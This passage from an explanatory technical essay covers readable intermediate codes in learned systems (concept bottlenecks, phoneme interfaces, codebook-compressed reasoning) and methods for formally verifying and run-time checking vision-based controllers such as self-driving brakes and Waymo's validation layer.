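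Having a person correct concepts at test time helps more with wrong concepts than with leakage. When Koh and colleagues supplied the true values of two X-ray concepts, the error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, independent training gave the best result, probably because its decoder was trained on true values. But correction takes an expert's time for every image, and it can make predictions worse in a model that leaks.

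The bird results overstate how well human correction would work. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote, so the "true" values depended on the species the model was trying to identify. A birdwatcher looking at one photograph would sometimes disagree with those values.

### Phonemes between a speech encoder and a language model

Some systems can use symbols that people already read, such as linguists' standard alphabet for phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to link a speech encoder to the language model Qwen3-1.7B for transcription. One used a learned connector that passed on continuous vectors. The other used a recogniser that wrote the recording as phonemes, which the language model then turned into ordinary spelling.

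The table shows the percentage of words each system got wrong. The English tests used the WavLM-base encoder, and the middle column shows results for a connector attached to it after extra training on phonemes.

| Recordings | Connector | Connector, phoneme-trained encoder | Phonemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, clean | 3.08 | 2.85 | 2.78 |
| English, harder | 7.66 | 6.79 | 6.75 |
| Tatar | 33.58 | – | 17.44 |

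In English, a connector attached to the same encoder did almost as well, so most of the improvement came from training the encoder on phonemes. Making the output readable at least did not reduce accuracy here. The format of the phonemes also mattered. The English figures are for phonemes grouped into words, while an unbroken string of single phonemes gave error rates of 3.37% and 7.56%.

For Tatar, with only 20 hours of training recordings, using phonemes nearly halved the error rate. Both systems used the same frozen encoder, but it may have favoured the phoneme system because its developers had trained it to recognise phonemes in ten languages, including Tatar.

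The phoneme strings are all that the language model receives about the recording. In the most accurate version, it receives eight alternative strings, one at a time, and produces candidate transcripts for each. The system then picks the transcript with the highest total probability, giving more weight to strings that the recogniser scored as more likely. To retrace the choice, a person would need all eight strings and their weights, which the language model never receives. Using a single string makes the choice much simpler to retrace and raises the error rates only to 2.94% and 7.19%.

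Li and colleagues froze the recogniser while they trained the language model, so the language model's errors could not change how the recogniser used the phoneme symbols. If developers trained both together without a loss on the phonemes, the recogniser might stop using the symbols for the sounds they normally represent.

Phonemes suit transcription, but a phoneme string has no symbol for a cough or a sarcastic tone. An assistant that needs to respond to these would need additional symbols or a second path for the sound, and a continuous second path would reintroduce an unreadable code.

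### A codebook that a text decoder can read

A new set of symbols can also come with its own translator. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, use this approach to shorten the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers a mathematics question:

1. They turn written reasoning into pictures of text, and the encoder of DeepSeek-OCR2, a later version of DeepSeek-OCR, compresses each picture into a few vectors.
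2. A quantiser replaces each vector with one of 10,000 codebook entries, and a text decoder learns to recover the written reasoning from those entries. Its errors also train the codebook.
3. A language model learns to produce the entries itself, followed by an answer.

The next table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets. The models are versions of Qwen3-VL.

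| Test | No reasoning | Codebook entries | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 26.2 | 63.3 (6.5) | 81.2 (127) |
| GSM-Hard, 4B | 9.5 | 18.3 (7.0) | 53.4 (191) |
| MATH-500, 2B | 20.8 | 34.0 (28.9) | 29.2 (325) |
| MATH-500, 8B | 33.5 | 54.0 (29.5) | 69.4 (311) |

The codebook greatly shortens the text but usually lowers accuracy. The comparison is also biased in its favor, because only the codebook models received a final stage of reinforcement learning. Without that stage, the 4B codebook model scored 48.0% on GSM8K.

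The model receives the codebook entries, and the text decoder separately translates them into readable text for people. Unlike the phonemes, this text isn't used by the model to answer. In one example, the translation changed "Eliza" to "Ethan", and in another it changed metres to miles. Chang and colleagues consider these errors inconsequential because the arithmetic was right. But someone who checks only the translation can't tell whether an error comes from the text decoder or from the model's reasoning.

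Some errors are unavoidable at this length. Each entry is chosen from 10,000, so it holds about 13.3 bits, and 6.5 entries hold about 86. The ReconSpan study measured 3.6 bits per token for ordinary text. At that rate, 86 bits are enough for roughly 24 tokens, but the written solutions average 127. Mathematical solutions may be more predictable than ordinary text, but the text decoder doesn't receive the question and has to guess any name or unit that the entries leave out.

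Training encourages useful translations. During reinforcement learning, the system earns a reward if a frozen language model reaches the right answer when given the question and the translated reasoning. Removing this reward lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 63.3% to 59.6%. However, the frozen model might solve an easy question without the translation, and even a translation that leads it to the right answer may not describe what the answering model did with the entries.

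Researchers could test this with an edit like the one in the rabbit rhyme. They would change one number in the written reasoning, turn the text back into codebook entries, and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

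## Proofs and run-time checks for systems built on learned encoders

Training an encoder on named concepts or phonemes makes its code easier to inspect, but it doesn't limit what the system will do with an input that nobody has tried. Verification sets such a limit with a proof, which needs:

- a set of inputs, such as every image within two brightness levels of a given photograph at each pixel
- a property, such as a braking command above 0.5
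- bounds on the output that hold for every input in the set

A verifier is a program that computes the bounds. It works out the range of values each layer could produce and uses that range as the input to the next layer. Testing can't supply the bounds because the sets of inputs have too many members to try.

### One interval through a small layer

Suppose x is the brightness of one pixel and lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A small layer computes

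h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1), h₂ = ReLU(1 − 2x), y = h₁ + h₂

and the property to prove is y < 0.3. Over this range, 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. The same is true of h₂. Adding the two intervals puts y between 0 and 0.4.

These bounds are sound, meaning they include every value that can occur, but they are too loose to prove the property. y never exceeds 0.2 because h₁ and h₂ are never positive at the same time, but the interval calculation doesn't account for this.

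Splitting the input range solves the problem here. For x between 0.4 and 0.5, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 0.2. For x between 0.5 and 0.6, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 0.2. Therefore y < 0.3 on both halves, which completes the proof. Verifiers for real networks split input ranges the same way, and many also replace plain intervals with linear bounds, which record how each value depends on the input.

A scrambled code can make a proof harder, even though verification doesn't require knowing what any coordinate of the code means. In the earlier driving example, suppose the speed is between 18 and 22 m/s and the distance is between 28 and 32 metres. The time left is then at most 32/18 ≈ 1.78 seconds, which is below the two-second threshold, so the car always brakes.

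If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the same speeds and distances give a first coordinate between −9.90 and −4.24 and a second between 32.53 and 38.18. Rotating those intervals back gives speeds of 16–24 m/s and distances of 26–34 metres. These wider ranges allow the time left to be as much as 34/16 ≈ 2.13 seconds, so the proof fails even though the car behaves exactly as before. Linear bounds avoid this loss because they can represent a rotation exactly, but a non-linear mixture may loosen them too.

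### No formula for a pedestrian

When a system's inputs are camera images, the hardest part is often stating what to prove. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, note that not every array of 256 × 256 × 3 numbers is a valid picture of the real world. A proof about all such arrays would have to cover random noise, on which a network may do anything, and nobody has a formula for picking out the arrays a camera could produce.

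The property to be proved is just as hard to state. Stating formally that a car brakes for every pedestrian requires a rule for deciding which input arrays contain a pedestrian. If a trained detector supplies that rule, the proof does not cover pedestrians the detector misses.

Researchers usually state the property they want to check in physical terms, for example that the distance to an obstacle stays above zero. They then need to know which images the camera could produce at each distance and speed.

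### Small pixel changes and shifts in viewpoint

The simplest kind of proof starts from one photograph and lets every pixel vary a little. Using a photograph means no one has to define what a stop sign looks like. The proof might show that a network still recognises the sign if each pixel's brightness changes by up to 5%. This covers sensor noise and small deliberate alterations to that photograph, but a photograph of another sign needs another proof.

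Separate limits on each pixel represent movement poorly. Suppose a row of five pixels shows an object as one white pixel on black, written 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. If the object moves one place to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Limits that allow both rows must let the second and third pixels vary from 0 to 1, so they also allow rows with no white pixels or two. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel. Limits wide enough to include that change would be too loose to prove anything useful.

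Their method bounds the movement itself:

1. They divide the scene into parts, such as the two arms of a jointed pendulum, and mark which pixels belong to each.
2. For a range of arm angles, they compute upper and lower bounds on every pixel as linear functions of each part's movement.
3. They combine the bounds for the parts into bounds on the whole image.
4. They carry these through the controller and the equations of motion, which gives a range of possible next states, and repeat the process from there.

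The tests used three simulated tasks, with controllers that learned to map pixels to actions. For colour images of 100 × 100 pixels, bounding the image for one step took 4.3 seconds for a single pendulum, 17.3 seconds for a pole balanced on a cart, and 26.2 seconds for a jointed pendulum. At 25 × 25 pixels, it took between 0.4 and 4.9 seconds. The bounds remained useful for several steps but loosened as errors accumulated.

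This guarantee doesn't rely on a learned model of the camera, because the researchers can write down how the simple drawings change with the state. They have no such rule for a street scene, where someone would have to specify how a pedestrian's outline changes as she turns and what she blocks from view.

### Searching for failures with a simulator

Simulators can render much more complicated scenes, but it is difficult to propagate bounds through them. Chakraborty and Bansal used a flight simulator to search for failures instead. They rendered the view from a taxiing aircraft at 101 × 101 × 101 combinations of sideways position, position along the runway and heading, about 1.03 million images. A network estimated the aircraft's sideways position and heading from each image, and a fixed rule turned these estimates into steering. From the results, they computed which starting states would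 take the aircraft off the runway.

Repeating the calculation with perfect estimates separated failures caused by the network from those the steering rule would have produced anyway. The network caused extra failures near the edges of the runway, particularly when the aircraft pointed away from the centre line and little of the runway was in the camera's view.

This method can find failures that random simulation would probably miss. But it samples the network only at the grid points, and a network's output can change sharply between them, so the method doesn't prove that a starting state is safe.

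### Bounding the whole loop with a stand-in camera

A learned image generator can replace the camera in a proof, because it is a neural network and a verifier can carry bounds through it. Let s be the physical state, z the viewing conditions, g the generator, C the controller and f the equations of motion. One step of the loop is

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, C(g(sₜ, z)))

The verifier starts with a small range of states. It bounds the images that g can produce from those states, then the actions that C can take on those images, and then uses f to bound the next states. If the bounds never include a collision, no run of this simulated loop that starts in the range can lead to a collision.

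Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, used this approach on three standard control tasks. Their controllers took 96 × 96-pixel greyscale images as input and output an action. Every layer of each controller was trained by reinforcement learning, and nothing required the intermediate layers to have a readable form.

Many earlier generators also received random numbers, which let them produce varied images of the same state. The numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody knows what range a proof should cover, and a wide range makes the bounds very loose. Geng and colleagues therefore trained a generator that produces exactly one image per state. Its loss penalised differences between the real and generated images, both in their pixels and in the controller's actions on them.

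The check divided the starting states into 3,600 to 6,400 cells per task and tested whether every state in a cell would reach the goal at step 20. It took 1.5 to 3.5 hours per task on 64 processor cores.

The result applies to the generated images, so they also estimated how far the simulated loop could drift from the original one. They ran both loops from the same randomly chosen starting states, recorded the largest gap between each pair of runs and sorted the gaps. With 99 pairs, for example, the largest gap in a new pair chosen in the same way has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded gap. They used this technique, called conformal prediction, to set a limit on the drift, then widened the final bounds by that limit.

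The table shows what share of the cells that reached the goal in tests the method could certify:

| Task | Limit on the gap | Certified for generated images | Certified after widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| MountainCar (driving up a hill) | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum (holding it upright) | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

CartPole shows how much a small error can tighten the bound that must be proved. The goal was to keep the pole within 12 degrees (0.209 radians) of upright. Allowing for a gap of 0.093 leaves 0.116 radians, so the verifier has to prove that the pole stays within about 6.7 degrees.

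The 95% also applies to starting states drawn from the whole set, not to each cell separately. On CartPole, the other 5% could fill 180 of the 3,600 cells, and the method wouldn't identify which ones. Because the researchers widened only the bounds for the last step, the statistical guarantee covers reaching the goal but not avoiding an obstacle along the way. The original loop was itself a simulation with rendered images.

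A later version of the paper, which adds a braking task, claims certificates only for the loop with generated images and leaves the statistical transfer to future work. It also reports that, on average, 67–78% of the excess width came from the generator and controller, and the rest came from the equations of motion. The generator and controller's share was highest for large starting ranges, so better physics calculations alone would do little for those ranges.

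### An emergency brake under a moving sun

A generator that produces one image per state can't represent changes in lighting. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) therefore gave their generator an input for the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. Their proofs allow the sun's height to change to any value in this range at every step, 20 times a second. This includes many impossible sequences, but also every constant height.

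The system is an emergency brake for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a 32 × 32 pixel colour image, and a second network uses that estimate and the car's true speed to decide how hard to brake. The researchers trained the first network on the correct distances, separately from the braking network, so the code is a single number in metres and the system does not test joint training.

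They divided the starting distances (0–60 metres) and speeds (0–30 m/s) into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they first simulated thousands of runs and marked the cell as falsified if any run ended in a collision. Otherwise they bounded the loop forwards from the start, splitting cells where necessary, then worked backwards from the collision to show that the car could not reach it.

The next table compares their results with those of an earlier method by Cai and colleagues. The grey images came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained to fool a discriminator.

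| Generator and method | GPU-hours | Verified cells | Falsified cells | Unresolved cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN, Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey GAN, new method | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour generator, new method | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the unresolved colour cells, and they estimated that analysing the full set would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. That is a lot of computation for one obstacle and a small camera model, whose colour generator has only 28,591 parameters.

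The number of falsified cells is a poor measure of the networks' quality. At full braking, the car in this model slows by 7.93 m/s every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. No controller could stop the car in time from about 32% of the starting area, which accounts for most of the falsified cells. Even without braking, the car slows by 2.53 m/s every second, which prevents a collision from just under 40% of the area. The networks' decisions therefore affect the outcome in only about 30% of the area. Still, at least about 800 of the verified colour cells include states where the car had to brake.

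The design of the encoder affected how much the researchers could prove. Within 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with a convolutional distance network, but only 10 with a larger network that used attention. The larger network was more accurate, however, with an average distance error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the convolutional one.

The proofs also have a gap, because Akinwande and colleagues don't claim that their bounds remain sound despite rounding errors in the software library that computes them.

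### From the stand-in to the real camera

Akinwande and colleagues state that they have no formal guarantee that their generator matches the camera it replaces. They trained it on images from the driving simulator CARLA, which leaves a gap between the generator and the simulator and another between the simulator and a real road. On unseen simulator images, the typical pixel error (RMSE) was 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 30 of the 255 brightness levels. The GAN they compared it with had a higher error of 0.191, but an error of 0.118 is still visible.

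Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state a condition that would close the gap. Let h(s, ω) be the real image in state s under real conditions ω. For every s and ω, there must be some generator input z such that

‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε

A verifier can then widen every generated image by ε before passing it to the controller. If the controller is safe on all the widened images, it is safe on the real ones too.

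Ma and colleagues assume that this condition holds and give no measured value for ε. Measuring ε would be difficult because it must cover the worst case over all states and conditions. A sample of photographs can show that a proposed ε is too small, but not that it is large enough.

A realistic ε may also make the proof fail. If ε limits the error at each pixel, it can't be smaller than the typical error over the same image. Letting each of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image vary by 0.118 in either direction would give it an interval covering nearly a quarter of the brightness range. The controller's possible actions on all the images within those intervals might then include both full braking and no braking.

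Their method combines this condition with random sampling. They draw N starting states, try to verify each one for all generator inputs, and count the number V that succeed. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of all starting states that are safe is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

They used 2,000 states, which makes the subtracted term about 0.03 at 95% confidence, so even verifying every sampled state would guarantee safety for only about 97% of starting states. They applied the method to 8 × 16-pixel greyscale images from an aircraft simulator, a driving simulator and a physical model car. For the model car, they adjusted the generator using 400 hand-labelled photographs, far too few to establish a worst-case error.

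### Checking every case of a quantised code

A quantised code makes the decoder's side of the proof much simpler, because the decoder's possible inputs form a known, finite list. If a decoder receives only one index into a codebook of 1,024 entries, running it on all 1,024 and checking every output is a complete proof about the decoder, with no need for intervals.

The number of cases grows quickly with more indices. This table assumes that the decoder can process 1,000 cases per second:

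| Indices received together | Possible codes | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 2 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 3 | about 1.1 billion | 12 days |
| 10 | about 10³⁰ | about 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

Verification takes more work if the decoder has other inputs. If the decoder also receives the car's speed, the verifier must compute bounds over the range of speeds for each of the 1,024 entries. If the decoder also uses earlier indices, the number of cases depends on how far back they go.

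Checking every entry does not show whether the encoder chose the right one. Suppose index 417 makes the car brake and index 88 makes it continue. The decoder may handle both correctly, but the car will still hit a child in its path if the encoder assigns index 88 to the scene.

Verifying the choice requires bounds on the encoder. If the quantiser picks the nearest entry, it chooses eₖ over another entry eⱼ whenever

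2(eⱼ − eₖ) · z < ‖eⱼ‖² − ‖eₖ‖²

For the earlier codebook with entries (1, 0) and (0, 1), the quantiser chooses the first entry whenever z's first number is larger than its second. If a verifier shows that the first number always lies between 0.8 and 1.0 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5, the quantiser will always choose the first entry. A codebook of 1,024 entries requires 1,023 such comparisons.

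The decoder then receives the same entry for every image in the set, so small changes in the encoder's output don't affect the result. Near a boundary between two entries, however, a tiny change can switch the index and completely change the decoder's output. The proof also still needs a definition of which images should produce the index, which brings back the problem of defining a pedestrian.

### Readable outputs beside a learned code

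A plan that a network has just made can be checked without proving how the network behaves on every possible image. Self-driving cars can run such checks while driving, if some part of the system produces information that the checks can use. Waymo and Tesla describe different designs, and the following accounts of them are company claims.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a post from December 2025, describes a model in which an encoder combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. A vision language model adds information about unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. The parts exchange learned embeddings, and gradients pass through the whole system during training, so this interface does not by itself make the embeddings readable to people.

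Waymo adds explicit outputs alongside the embeddings, including objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. The company says these outputs let it validate the system's behaviour on the road, run efficient simulations and provide feedback during training. A separate validation layer in the car checks the paths that the model generates.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, argues against systems that turn raw pixels directly into steering, because it is hard to understand how they reach a decision. It describes Waymo's validation layer as independent and says the layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. But it calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques. If learned networks make the final judgement, the layer needs verification too.

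In the December post, Waymo claims that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Even if that is right, the figure covers the whole service and doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes. Counts of the paths the layer rejected, and of how many of those would have led to a crash, would be more informative.

Tesla argues for end-to-end design. In a public post in October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, described a single network that turns camera images and other sensor data into driving commands, with gradients passing back to the inputs. He argued that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are hard to define, and that human judgement is easier to learn from data than to write as rules. In one of his examples, a car must choose between driving through a large puddle and briefly entering the oncoming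 lane. An object list might include the puddle but not how deep it looks.

Elluswamy also said that the network can produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space. The two companies therefore agree that learned codes should connect the parts of the system and that readable outputs are useful. In these statements, they disagree most clearly over Waymo's requirement for a separate check on the path.

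### A correct list and an independent check

A correct object list doesn't show that the planner used it. Suppose the list contains a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and the car slows down. The planner may have slowed for a red light, and the pedestrian may have had no effect on the path through the embeddings. To find out, engineers would have to change the embeddings, as with a probe. Deleting the pedestrian from the list wouldn't test this if the planner doesn't read the list.

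A separate check can still be useful even if it does not depend on how the planner works. If the car is moving at 10 m/s and the plan keeps its speed and lane, the car will reach the pedestrian's position in two seconds. A check that compares the planned path with the list can reject the plan, whatever the embeddings contained.

Part of this can be proved. Suppose the list gives every pedestrian's position to within 0.5 metres, and no pedestrian moves faster than 2 m/s. After t seconds, each pedestrian is at most 0.5 + 2t metres from the listed position. If the check accepts only paths that keep every part of the car farther than this from every listed position at each time t, a car that follows an accepted path cannot hit anyone on the list.

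The rule is easy to verify but too cautious for ordinary streets. At two seconds, it requires a distance of 4.5 metres, so it would reject many paths past people standing on a pavement. Developers could shorten the period and always keep an emergency stop available, or predict where each pedestrian will go. A learned prediction would allow smoother driving, but the guarantee would then depend on that prediction being right.

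The proof also depends on the object list being complete. Suppose the planner's encoder misses a pedestrian in one of every 10,000 encounters. If the check has its own detector, which misses one in 100 of the pedestrians the encoder misses, both fail in one encounter in a million. But if the check uses an object list from the planner's encoder, it misses every pedestrian the encoder misses, so both fail in one encounter in 10,000.

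So it matters where the check gets its information. Waymo calls its validation layer separate and independent, but doesn't specify in either post which inputs the layer uses. The December post says the decoder that generates paths also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on those signals or on the same encoder's objects, it could share some of the planner's mistakes. Even separate software can't catch a collision with an object missing from all of its inputs, though it can catch a bad path through a correctly listed object.

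A check can also reject a good plan because its own information is wrong. In the Drive-JEPA study, the simulator often did not confirm the information that led to a changed path. An unnecessary emergency stop can cause a rear-end crash, so developers need to test the replacement manoeuvre as well as the decision to reject the plan.
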